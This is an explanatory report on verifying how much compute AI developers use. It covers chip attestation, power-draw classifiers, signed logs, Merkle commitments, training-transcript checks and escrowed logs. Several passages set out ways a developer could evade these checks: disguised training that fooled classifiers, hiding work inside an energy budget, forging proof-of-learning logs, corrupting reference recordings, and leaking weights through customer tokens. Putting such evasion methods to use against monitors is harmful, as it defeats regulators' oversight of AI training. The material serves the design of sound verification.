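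James Petrie and three colleagues describe a more ambitious idea, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), in a 2025 report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. Inside a tamper-resistant case, a processor next to the AI chip would monitor the chip's work and its messages to other chips. When an agreement changed, the parties could load new rules as software instead of replacing the hardware. The device could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a run that exceeded a limit. Baker and colleagues group flexHEGs with network taps, some of which could be fitted to existing chips, but say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

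### What today's chips can do

An H100 can already sign an attestation of its firmware, but it lacks a protected path from the counters to the signature. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, or monitoring firmware that can attest to itself.

Rahman and Tajdari say a verifier could use their counter-based classifier against the hardware's owner only if three conditions hold. The owner's software must be unable to alter the readings. The chip must sign the readings in a way that prevents replay. It must also start only the approved classifier, since the owner could otherwise install one that labels everything as inference.

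Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is probably the closest thing on the market. According to the trade site Converge Digest, it is free for owners of H100-generation and newer data-center systems. An open-source program on the customer's server streams readings to Nvidia's cloud service and includes Nvidia's attestation tools. This is almost the reverse of an on-chip summary, because software under the customer's control collects detailed readings and sends them off-site. That suits a customer looking for faulty chips, but one who wanted to mislead a regulator could presumably send false readings.

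O'Gara and colleagues think firmware or driver updates may be enough for some mechanisms, while others need new chip designs. The H100, for example, has dedicated circuits for encrypting its connection to the main processor, but protecting a job spread over many chips would probably require similar circuits on the faster links between them. They warn that changes to AI hardware take significant time to reach commercial production, so they want the research to start before any law requires it. New hardware features would not help chips already installed, which Baker and colleagues say owners may have to replace if they prove insecure.

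The proposed US Chip Security Act sets a shorter timetable for a simpler function, a mechanism on exported AI chips for verifying whether someone has diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require this mechanism, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Periodic inspections could satisfy the requirement, so the deadline doesn't show how long a new chip feature would take.

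The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). A chip that signs replies to location checks would have the key that a signed meter needs, but not the protected counters.

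### How well classifiers cope with disguise

Unlike a meter, which only has to count, a classifier has to recognize training that someone may be trying to hide. Rahman and Tajdari tested such a classifier in five rounds, playing both attacker and defender. They used 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference, slowing the chip's clock and imitating cryptocurrency mining. After each round, they retrained the classifier on the disguises used so far and tested it on families it had not seen. Detection of the unseen families averaged 95.2%, excluding attackers who could study the classifier itself.

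Attackers with that access did much better, evading the previous version of the classifier up to 94% of the time in the final round. One trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. After retraining, the classifier detected 100% of the attacks it had been trained on, but as few as 43% of those it had not. These results give a verifier a reason to keep its classifier secret, but a developer will want to inspect any program that runs inside its chips.

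Disguises also slow training. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tried on an H200 cut its speed by between 28% and 69%. Using a probe that measures electrical current and a classifier trained on other disguises, they detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. They detected the fourth, which updates only a small set of added parameters and surrounds those updates with ordinary inference, between 48% and 88% of the time. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power during the optimizer update. They wrote that rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would detect a new one.

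Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises in simulations of whole facilities, and only one worked well. It varied the amount of work in each training step so much that the regular cycle disappeared from up to 73% of five-minute recordings. The detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs over a day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training tests, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for the 33-day run, the developer would need 64 to 121 days on the same chips, which would give the verifier more chances to notice the run.

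More detailed counters may not be a practical alternative. Rahman and Tajdari discuss WAVE, a 2026 system that identifies types of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. Its profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so nobody could leave it on in a working data center.

### Learning only from permitted work

Classifiers trained on known disguises may miss new ones. In the November 2026 experiment, Kimpson avoided this by fitting the model only to the permitted work, which was idling and inference. A current sensor around the power supply of a single H200 recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training.

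The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows of prohibited training, including training under five disguises. When training alternated with declared inference, the alarm came after a median of three seconds. The model raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one false alarm in about 350 hours to one in about an hour and a half. For 16,000 chips, the estimate is 1,800 false alarms an hour, but the true number could be anywhere between roughly 50 and 10,000.

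The check depends on the reference recording. An incomplete recording is easy to notice. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, and any operator would complain. A corrupted recording is more dangerous. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording what is supposed to be inference, the monitor treats that training as normal. It can then miss hidden training later without raising extra alarms on honest work, so nothing suggests that the reference is bad.

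Kimpson's remedy is a positive control, in which the verifier runs some prohibited training and checks that the monitor raises an alarm. The control presumably has to resemble whatever training the operator secretly included in the recording, since a monitor that has learned to accept one kind of training may still flag another.

An experiment on one chip also can't show how the method would work in a data center. The model that Kimpson trained had 168 million parameters, about 1/1,200 as many as the one in the 33-day run. In a large cluster, chips often pause to wait for one another, and customers' requests vary through the day. A developer that updates its models every few weeks would need new reference recordings each time, and each recording session would be another chance for someone to corrupt them.

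### Why a power meter can't count operations

Recognizing training is easier than measuring how much took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues work out how many undeclared operations a developer could hide behind an honest-looking electricity bill. An operation doesn't have a fixed energy cost. It depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, where the data is stored and even the values being multiplied, all of which the developer controls. Leaving out uncertainty about idle power and cooling, the energy limit on hidden work is

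hidden share = declared share × (highest cost − lowest cost) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

The declared and hidden shares of work are both fractions of what the machine could do at full speed. A developer can hide work by using as little energy as possible for its declared work, letting the verifier assume that it used more, and using the difference for something else. For example, with invented figures, if declared work takes up 40% of capacity and uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.5, the hidden share could also be 40%. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free.

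From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated a worst-case share of 1.16 for hidden work. The share can exceed one because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. One schedule designed to match the expected energy hid a share of at least 0.41. The worst-case share fell to 0.059 under the strictest extra conditions, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage.

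The 16,000 chips could do 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 33 days at full speed. If the A100 fractions applied to them, a share of 0.41 would be about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as the whole declared run. Even a share of 0.059 would be about a quarter of the EU threshold. So a power sensor can help a verifier decide whether a cluster was training, but it can't replace a trustworthy count of operations for a compute threshold.

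### Who has to trust whom

A verifier who uses an on-chip summary has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and whoever controls the firmware and signing keys. For leading AI chips, those companies are mostly Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A flaw in one widely used design could let developers forge statements on every chip with that flaw. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this approach, though they think it could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

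The developer also has to trust these companies, because it needs the chip to send out only the summary. The developer can read each statement before passing it on, which would expose a crude leak, but a malicious chip could still hide a few bits in the signature.

An external sensor lets the verifier rely on its own equipment, but Gargiulo and Kulp point out that it requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. A fine-grained current trace can also reveal facts about the model, so the developer has to trust the verifier with the raw signal. Analyzing the trace in a sealed box at the data center and releasing only the alarm would reduce that problem, if both sides could examine the box.

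A US or EU regulator checking a domestic developer can probably accept Nvidia's claims about its chips, backed by law and product testing, but a government that suspects Nvidia of working with Washington can't accept them.

### Fears of backdoors

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that outsiders could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 in China. The regulator told Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and US experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technologies were already mature.

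Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control, according to CTV News. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the denial within a week (MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025)). The company's post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued that such features should not exist. Nvidia has described Fleet Intelligence as an optional, read-only service that can't change how a chip behaves (Converge Digest). The company has a strong commercial interest in giving these assurances. The regulator's reasons concerned what American politicians wanted and what Nvidia could build, which is not evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

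The broader objection applies to any chip that can report on its owner, not only the H20. Such a chip has a secret key, trusted firmware and a channel to someone else, and the same parts could support more intrusive functions. One example is "offline licensing", which O'Gara and colleagues describe in the same report that covers signed metering. A chip would stop working after a set amount of computation unless its owner obtained a new license from a regulator. They also acknowledge that governments could use hardware mechanisms to extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

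Supporters reply that a rule limited to data-center AI chips would leave phones and home computers alone. Those chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite. Supporters also argue that reliable reporting might persuade governments to relax export controls, which would give chipmakers more customers. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any mechanism that also serves as an enforcement tool and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. They also want openly published, heavily vetted designs for the security features, and ways to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design.

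These safeguards work best for a device with one narrow function. An owner could have an expert confirm that a meter's circuits can count and sign but have no connection to the power supply or clock. Firmware updates weaken that assurance, because a program that only reports this year could enforce a limit next year. FlexHEGs would make such changes easy by design, so who can approve an update matters more than what the device does when it is installed. For a compute threshold, a simple meter with fixed functions would give a buyer less to fear, but it would have to be replaced if the rule changed.

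## Sealed logs that are opened only on challenge

A sealed log lets the verifier go back to the detailed readings if a new question comes up, which an on-chip summary doesn't allow. The developer stores the full log and publishes a commitment, a short code that hides the log's contents but no longer matches if the log is changed. The verifier can challenge particular entries months later. The developer then opens those entries by showing them in a form that the verifier can check against the published code, while the rest of the log stays sealed.

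### Fixing a record without showing it

A commitment must be binding and hiding. Binding means the developer can't find a second record that fits the same code, and hiding means the code gives no practical help in working out the record.

A plain hash binds the developer to a record, but it hides the record only if the record is hard to guess. If the developer publishes the hash of one number, the 12,500,000 chip-hours of the 33-day run, a competitor can hash every whole number up to 100 million and see which one matches. This takes a laptop about a minute. The same attack works on dates, chip counts and short job names.

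The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the developer adds to the record before hashing:

commitment = hash(salt, record)

A 256-bit salt has about 10^77 possible values, so the competitor can no longer try every combination. To open the commitment, the developer hands over the record and the salt, and the verifier recomputes the hash. Each entry needs its own salt, because if the whole log shared one, the first opening would let the verifier guess the other entries.

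### Opening one entry out of eight

Publishing a separate commitment for every entry would be clumsy for a large log. A Merkle tree combines the commitments into one code, called the root. For a log of eight entries, the developer hashes each entry with its salt, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | R = hash(P, Q) |
| Halves | P = hash(A, B), Q = hash(C, D) |
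| Pairs | A = hash(h1, h2), B = hash(h3, h4), C = hash(h5, h6), D = hash(h7, h8) |
| Entries | h1 to h8, one salted hash per entry |

The developer publishes only the root, R. To open entry 3, it hands over the entry, its salt, and the hashes h4, A and Q. The verifier computes h3 from the entry and salt, B from h3 and h4, P from A and B, and R from P and Q. If the result matches the published root, entry 3 was in the log when the developer published the root. The verifier learns nothing about the contents of the other seven entries, because their salts are still secret.

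Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to each opening. With one entry per chip-hour, the log of the 33-day run has 12.5 million entries, so each opening needs 24 hashes, or less than 800 bytes.

### Preventing later changes

If the developer published its only root after the run, it could have written the entire log on the last day. It should therefore commit as it goes along. Each night it builds a tree over the day's entries and hashes the root together with the previous night's code:

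code for day n = hash(code for day n − 1, root for day n)

If the developer later changes an entry from day 5, every code from day 5 to day 33 changes too. But the developer can recompute them all in almost no time, so the chain protects the log only if someone else holds dated copies of the codes. The developer could send them to the regulator or a timestamping service, or post them on a blockchain. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies that train models for clients record their commitments on a blockchain. A public record also stops a developer from keeping two logs and showing a different one to each regulator.

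### How many entries to open

Before relying on the log for compute accounting, the verifier can test it by opening a random sample. If a fraction f of the entries is false, one random opening misses them with probability 1 − f, and k openings all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. Therefore

chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the entries are false, opening 299 of them finds at least one false entry with 95% probability. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if only 0.1% are false, 3,200 openings give a 96% chance of finding one. The number of openings needed depends on the share of the log that the violation takes up, not on the log's size.

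A hidden run at the EU threshold needs about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. That is 32% of the 21.5 million chip-hours that the developer with 28,000 chips declared, so eight openings would give a 95% chance of finding a false entry. At a company of Anthropic's estimated size, the same run would be only 0.8% of a month's chip-hours, and the verifier would need about 375 openings for the same chance, which is still manageable.

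The formula assumes all entries cover the same amount of compute. If the log had one entry per job, this developer would have 48 entries for the month. Opening ten at random would have only a 21% chance of including a particular false entry, even if it covered a job that used half the chips. The verifier should therefore choose entries with probability proportional to their compute.

The formula also assumes that the verifier recognizes every false entry it opens. If the verifier recognizes only half of them, it must open 598 entries instead of 299.

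Finally, the developer must not be able to predict the sample before it commits to its logs, and the verifier should not be able to pick entries out of curiosity. A coin-flip protocol solves both problems. Each side commits to a random number, both sides reveal their numbers, and the two numbers together determine the sample.

### What the openings reveal

Suppose each entry names its job, and the verifier opens the entries for 299 of the company's 21.5 million chip-hours. On average, 174 will come from the large run in Texas, 83 from customer service in Ohio and 42 from the experiments in Iowa. The verifier will almost certainly see Iowa's largest job and most or all of the five medium ones, but only about ten of the 40 small ones. Sampling therefore suits a compute threshold, because it reveals large jobs and misses many small ones. But a verifier that draws a new sample every month will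 gradually learn more about the research program. Only the people who check the opened entries see these details, while everyone else sees one 32-byte code a day.

Checking whether an entry is true can reveal much more. To confirm that a training step happened as described, the verifier needs the code, the training text, and the weights before and after the step. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole model, so opening even one such entry gives away the developer's most valuable secret. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not keep data private during disputes. Other proposals would have the developer open these entries only inside a sealed facility that re-runs the step and reports whether the result matches.

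### Shavit's snapshots and transcripts

Many proposals for checking AI training in this way build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In Shavit's design, firmware on each chip pauses the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand. The developer stores the copy. The chip either keeps a hash of the copy in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

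The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and weights saved during training. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript. Inspectors then choose some chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering, and read out the weight hashes stored on them. For each hash, the developer must identify the transcript that leads to those weights. Shavit expects it to be very hard to find a different legitimate training run that produces exactly the same weights.

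In Shavit's examples, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. The 33-day run crosses the EU threshold after about 18 days, so each Texas chip has a 77% chance of saving at least one snapshot after that. If the inspectors choose from all 28,000 of the developer's chips, each chip they examine has a 44% chance of holding such a snapshot. Examining four chips would give them a 90% chance of finding at least one such snapshot.

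Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 chips and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a violation within 30 days of the end of the run. This assumes the run reaches twice the limit, since snapshots taken before it passes the limit are not evidence of a violation. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would be needed, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

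### Whether a developer could forge a transcript

Shavit's design borrows from proof-of-learning. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed this method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), partly so that someone could show they had trained a model instead of stealing it. The trainer logs the order of the data and saves the weights at intervals. A verifier repeats some of the training steps and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a log would take at least as much work as training the model.

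That turned out to be wrong. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that forged logs could pass the check with less computation. They concluded that nobody could make the method provably robust without a better theory of how deep learning works.

Shavit's problem is harder still, because a developer hiding a violation can work from the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost. Shavit left secure transcripts as an open problem but suggested that developers commit to their settings and data before training starts, when they can't know which weights the chips will save. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the training data may not exist until the model produces it.

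A follow-up, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), repeats the training for only a few segments and applies tests that take less compute to all of them. In 2026, Su and colleagues evaded both this method and proof-of-learning in at least one test of each.

### Why honest re-runs differ

A verifier can't demand identical weights, because repeating the same training run on different hardware gives slightly different ones, even when the developer is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of units, and different models split them differently. The resulting rounding differences grow over many training steps.

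These differences make comparing hashes useless, so the verifier has to accept any result within some tolerance, which a forger can exploit.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make the trainer's and auditor's results identical. Both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the result of each layer to 32 bits. Two chips usually round to the same number, but they may round differently when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

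They tested the method on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. On three types of Nvidia chip, every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights. The method multiplied the trainer's time by 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by 1.3 to 1.7. For GPT-2, the rounding log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights.

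Once honest runs produce identical results, a Merkle tree also makes disputes quick to settle. The two sides compare roots, then follow the branches that differ until they reach the first saved weights on which they disagree. With a thousand sets of saved weights, this takes about ten comparisons.

But each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, while each step of the 33-day run covers 5.3 million. Even if the rounding log grew only with the number of tokens, it would take up about 200 gigabytes per step and more than 500 petabytes for the whole run.

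### Exact repetition in 2026

Developers can now repeat training exactly without rounding logs, at least on the same hardware with the same settings. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists an overhead of only 2% for Megatron Core, a widely used training system. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), training for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 is deterministic end to end. A verifier with the same type of chip and a full record of the settings could therefore compare hashes directly.

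Reproducing results exactly is harder on different hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces an Nvidia chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, provided the auditor knows which chip did the original work. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s so that anyone can repeat any step on other hardware, including Apple's chips, and get identical results. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. They published all the data and code, so the project did not test whether the method works when these are kept confidential.

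In November, Rhyner and colleagues considerably reduced the overhead for training with 4-bit numbers. Their system produced identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips over 200 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model. In their larger speed tests, it increased training time by 12% to 61%.

Su and colleagues instead accept small differences. They compare gradients, the adjustments calculated for the parameters, and set the tolerance by measuring how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips. Their system caught every attack they tried and added 14.3% to the computation. However, it covers only further training of existing models, and they don't claim it detects every deviation.

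It also rejected an average of 0.055% of honest segments when the chips and settings varied. If such errors are independent, opening 299 segments would flag an honest developer about 15% of the time. A single mismatch would therefore justify a closer look but not a penalty.

Saving the weights also takes a lot of storage. Donaghy and colleagues saved them every 100 steps, which for the 33-day run would mean 28,000 copies totaling 11 petabytes. Saving them every 2,000 steps, the longest interval Su and colleagues tested, would reduce this to 560 terabytes. But the run would then have only 1,400 segments, and opening 299 of them would mean repeating a fifth of the training.

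Rounding differences are now mainly a problem of overhead, but forgery remains unsolved. Repeating a computation exactly removes the tolerance for rounding differences that forgers exploited, but a developer might still design code or data to mislead a verifier that repeats only part of a run. Baker and colleagues listed tests for such deception among the open problems in 2025, and nobody appears to have published a provably secure method.

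### Why the log needs an independent witness

A commitment makes later changes to a log detectable, but it does not ensure that the log was true or complete when the developer committed to it. If a developer logs its chips as idle during a secret run, every opening will still match the Merkle root. If it leaves the run out, the verifier has no entry to open.

Omissions are easier to detect than false entries, because the verifier can require an entry for every chip and every hour, then choose chips and hours to check from its own inventory. To discover that a chip logged as idle was busy, the verifier needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware provides this evidence. For a simple claim like "idle", a power sensor may be enough.

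A network tap can provide more detailed evidence without relying on the chip. Cankaya and colleagues propose routing all data that enters or leaves the cluster through a device that hashes and timestamps it. The device sends the verifier only the hashes, while the developer stores the traffic itself. If the verifier challenges a hash, the developer has to supply the matching data and show, in a sealed facility, that the declared work produces the same output.

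The developer might worry that the device secretly sends the verifier more than hashes. So an optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

A tap at the edge of the cluster is meant to keep results from leaving unnoticed, but it does not record the training inside. This makes it more useful against a secret weapons project than for enforcing a compute threshold, since a run can break a threshold rule without its results ever leaving the building. Taps on the links between chips could record the training traffic itself, but Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to confirm from that traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

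Some information could also get past the tap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if re-runs are not exact, a developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token it sends to customers. A fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Exact re-runs would prevent most of this leakage. A developer could also send signals by faking hardware failures, but only at about a thousand bits a day.

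The device is still a design. A simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. Others have built hardware that performs similar tasks at the higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### When the developer cannot or will not open an entry

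A developer may fail to open an entry because a disk broke, because a contract required it to delete a customer's text, or because the entry would expose a violation. The verifier can't tell these reasons apart. If it chose another entry each time, a dishonest developer could avoid opening any false entry by claiming to have lost it. The verifier therefore has to treat an unopened entry as false until the developer gives a convincing explanation.

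Shavit treats a refusal as an indication of guilt, as in a financial audit. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, a trainer that withholds a requested value past the deadline can fail the audit. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state doesn't cooperate, and that an agreement could also make non-cooperation itself a violation. For domestic regulation, treating non-cooperation as a separate offense seems fairer, because the regulator could fine a company for the missing record without claiming to know what was in it.

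The verifier probably has to allow for some honest losses. If a developer accidentally loses one entry in a thousand, a sample of 299 entries will include a lost one 26% of the time. If the verifier tolerates one entry per sample that the developer fails to open, its chance of catching a developer with 1% false entries falls from 95% to 80%, and it needs to sample 473 entries to get back to 95%.

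The verifier could also require developers to report losses promptly and include the reports in the nightly hash chain. A disk failure that a developer reported in March is more believable than one it first reports in June, after a challenge. Shavit recommends an investigation if many chips disappear along with the hashes stored on them.

To protect customer privacy, a developer can delete a customer's text and its salt while keeping the hash, which then reveals nothing about the text. But the verifier should specify beforehand which kinds of entry the developer may delete and how long it must keep them before doing so. Otherwise the developer could cite customer privacy to excuse any missing record.

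## Depositing raw logs with a third party

A sealed log stays with the developer, so the verifier may never see an entry that the developer has lost or refuses to open. Escrow avoids this by having the developer deposit a copy of its raw logs with a third party, the custodian, which may release them only under conditions the parties agreed beforehand. The custodian normally doesn't read the logs, but it can hand them over even if the developer no longer wants to cooperate. An outside auditor, by contrast, reads the records at the developer's offices and leaves them there.

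No AI developer appears to have deposited its raw compute logs with a third party. The evidence about such deposits comes from software, finance and telephone encryption, and from the outside reviewers who now read confidential material at AI companies.

### Who holds the logs and the key

In the simplest arrangement, a single custodian, such as an accounting firm, holds a readable copy of the logs. The 400 billion counter readings from the 33-day run take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one hard drive. Even 11 petabytes of saved weights would cost about $11,000 a month to store at a dollar per terabyte, a typical price for archive storage. But a custodian with the weights would have the model itself, so to report against a compute threshold, the developer can keep the weights and deposit their hashes with the readings and job records.

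If the developer deposits its logs every night, it can't rewrite last month's entries after a complaint. But a deposit, like a commitment, doesn't show that the entries were true.

If a single custodian holds the raw logs, its staff could read or sell them. To prevent this, the developer can encrypt each day's log with a new key, give the encrypted log to the custodian, and split the key among several holders. In the standard method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, any k of the n holders can rebuild the key, but fewer than k learn nothing about it.

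For a 3-of-5 split, suppose the key is 42. The developer picks two random numbers, here 17 and 8, and calculates a share for each holder x from 1 to 5:

share = (42 + 17x + 8x²) mod 101

"Mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. The five shares are 67, 7, 64, 36 and 24. If holders 1, 2 and 3 cooperate, they can recover the key:

key = (3 × 67 − 3 × 7 + 64) mod 101 = 244 mod 101 = 42

Other groups of three use different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 can't narrow down the key on their own, because any number from 0 to 100 could still be the key, depending on the third share. Real systems do the same with much larger numbers.

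The choice of k is a compromise between the risk of theft and the risk of loss. Suppose each of five holders has a 10% chance of having its share stolen and a 10% chance of becoming unavailable, independently of the others.

| Holders needed | Chance that a thief gets enough shares | Chance that too few holders remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
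| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures are too optimistic if all five holders use the same software or answer to the same government. Because each day's logs have a separate key, the holders can unlock only the days in dispute. They also don't have to assemble a key in one place. In threshold decryption, each holder uses its share to calculate part of the result, and the parts combine into the readable log.

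In a third form, the custodian never releases the log. A program in a trusted execution environment reads the deposit and answers only questions from an approved list, such as whether any job used more than 10^25 FLOP. Both sides can inspect the program beforehand and use the attestation to check that the custodian is running that version. The list has to be short and fixed, because a verifier who could choose a new threshold for each question could find a total between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP to within about 1% with nine yes-or-no answers.

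The hardware is another weak point, because a dishonest custodian could physically attack the machine in its own building. In 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD trusted execution environments. It requires physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.

### What a release rule has to specify

The third party might release the logs after a failed check, a court order, a serious incident or, between states, a formal challenge under a treaty. A failed check is the easiest of these to define, for example as a gap of more than 5% in the compute accounting. An incident may be more urgent, but people will disagree about what counts as serious.

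The rule also has to name whoever decides that the trigger has occurred. If the verifier decides alone, escrow gives it access whenever it likes. If the developer has to agree, the arrangement is no better than a sealed log. A rule for the developer with 28,000 chips might look like this:

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Independent evidence contradicts a compute report, and the EU's AI Office describes the contradiction in writing |
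| Decision | Three of five keyholders confirm that the trigger has occurred |
| Amount | First a yes-or-no answer from the custodian program, then job records for the cluster and dates in dispute |
| Recipient | Two named investigators, who may not pass the records on |
| Notice and appeal | The developer has ten days to ask a judge to stop the release |
| Deletion | The investigators delete the records 90 days after the case ends, and the custodian deletes each log after three years unless a case is open |

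Suppose the developer reports the 33 days in Texas as two runs for separate models, each using 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. A former employee then tells the AI Office that there was only one model.

The AI Office sends the employee's statement to the keyholders, who confirm the trigger and notify the developer. Ten days later, the custodian program compares the hash of the last weights the first job saved with the hash of the weights the second job started with. If they match, the second job continued the first, which brings the total to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to read the log.

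If the hashes differ, the result is inconclusive, because the developer could have altered a single parameter between the jobs. The holders then unlock the Texas job records, and the investigators may find that the second job began by loading a file that the first had written. The experiments in Iowa stay locked. If the records are also inconclusive, someone has to compare the weights. Two separately trained models have unrelated parameters, while a lightly edited copy is almost identical to the original. The developer would reasonably insist that this comparison take place in a sealed facility.

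Ten days' notice can give the developer time to appeal at little risk to the case, because the custodian already has the log. In an ordinary investigation, a suspect could use that time to destroy evidence.

### Earlier deposits of software, trades and keys

Companies that depend on another firm's software often require the supplier to deposit the source code with a custodian. Under the contract, the custodian typically releases the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The customer claims that this has happened, and the custodian informs the supplier, which has a short period to object. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator or a court decides.

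Deposits often turn out to be useless. Iron Mountain, long a leading custodian, reported that over 97% of the software deposits it analyzed were incomplete, and that 74% needed further input from the developers before the code would compile. Iron Mountain sold checks of deposits, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Still, a compute log full of unexplained job codes would be as useless as an incomplete program. Each quarter, the keyholders could unlock the log for one random day inside a sealed machine and test whether a program can read it and match it to the developer's reports.

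A custodian can fail by releasing too little data as well as too much, as financial regulators found with much larger deposits. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 countries agreed that companies should report privately negotiated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something like an interest rate, to central databases called trade repositories. Regulators were allowed to see the trades relevant to their duties, but the United States initially required foreign regulators to promise to cover a repository's legal costs before they could have access. The foreign regulators objected, and Congress repealed the condition in 2015. In 2016 the EU's markets regulator fined a repository €64,000 because the data it gave regulators had fallen as much as 62 days behind.

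The US Consolidated Audit Trail records orders across the stock and options markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission ordered it after investigators needed months to reconstruct the trading in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators can search the database without waiting for a trigger, so it lacks the main protection of escrow. It has cost roughly $250 million a year to run. Critics feared that hackers would steal investors' identities, and the commission let the database leave out Social Security numbers in 2020 and names and addresses in 2025. An investigator who needs a name can ask the broker. A compute deposit could likewise use codes for staff and projects, while the developer keeps the list that matches codes to names.

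The best-known failure is the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Each chip had a secret key, which the government split into two halves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one half and the Treasury Department held the other. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. Since both agencies belonged to the executive branch, the split gave little protection against the government.

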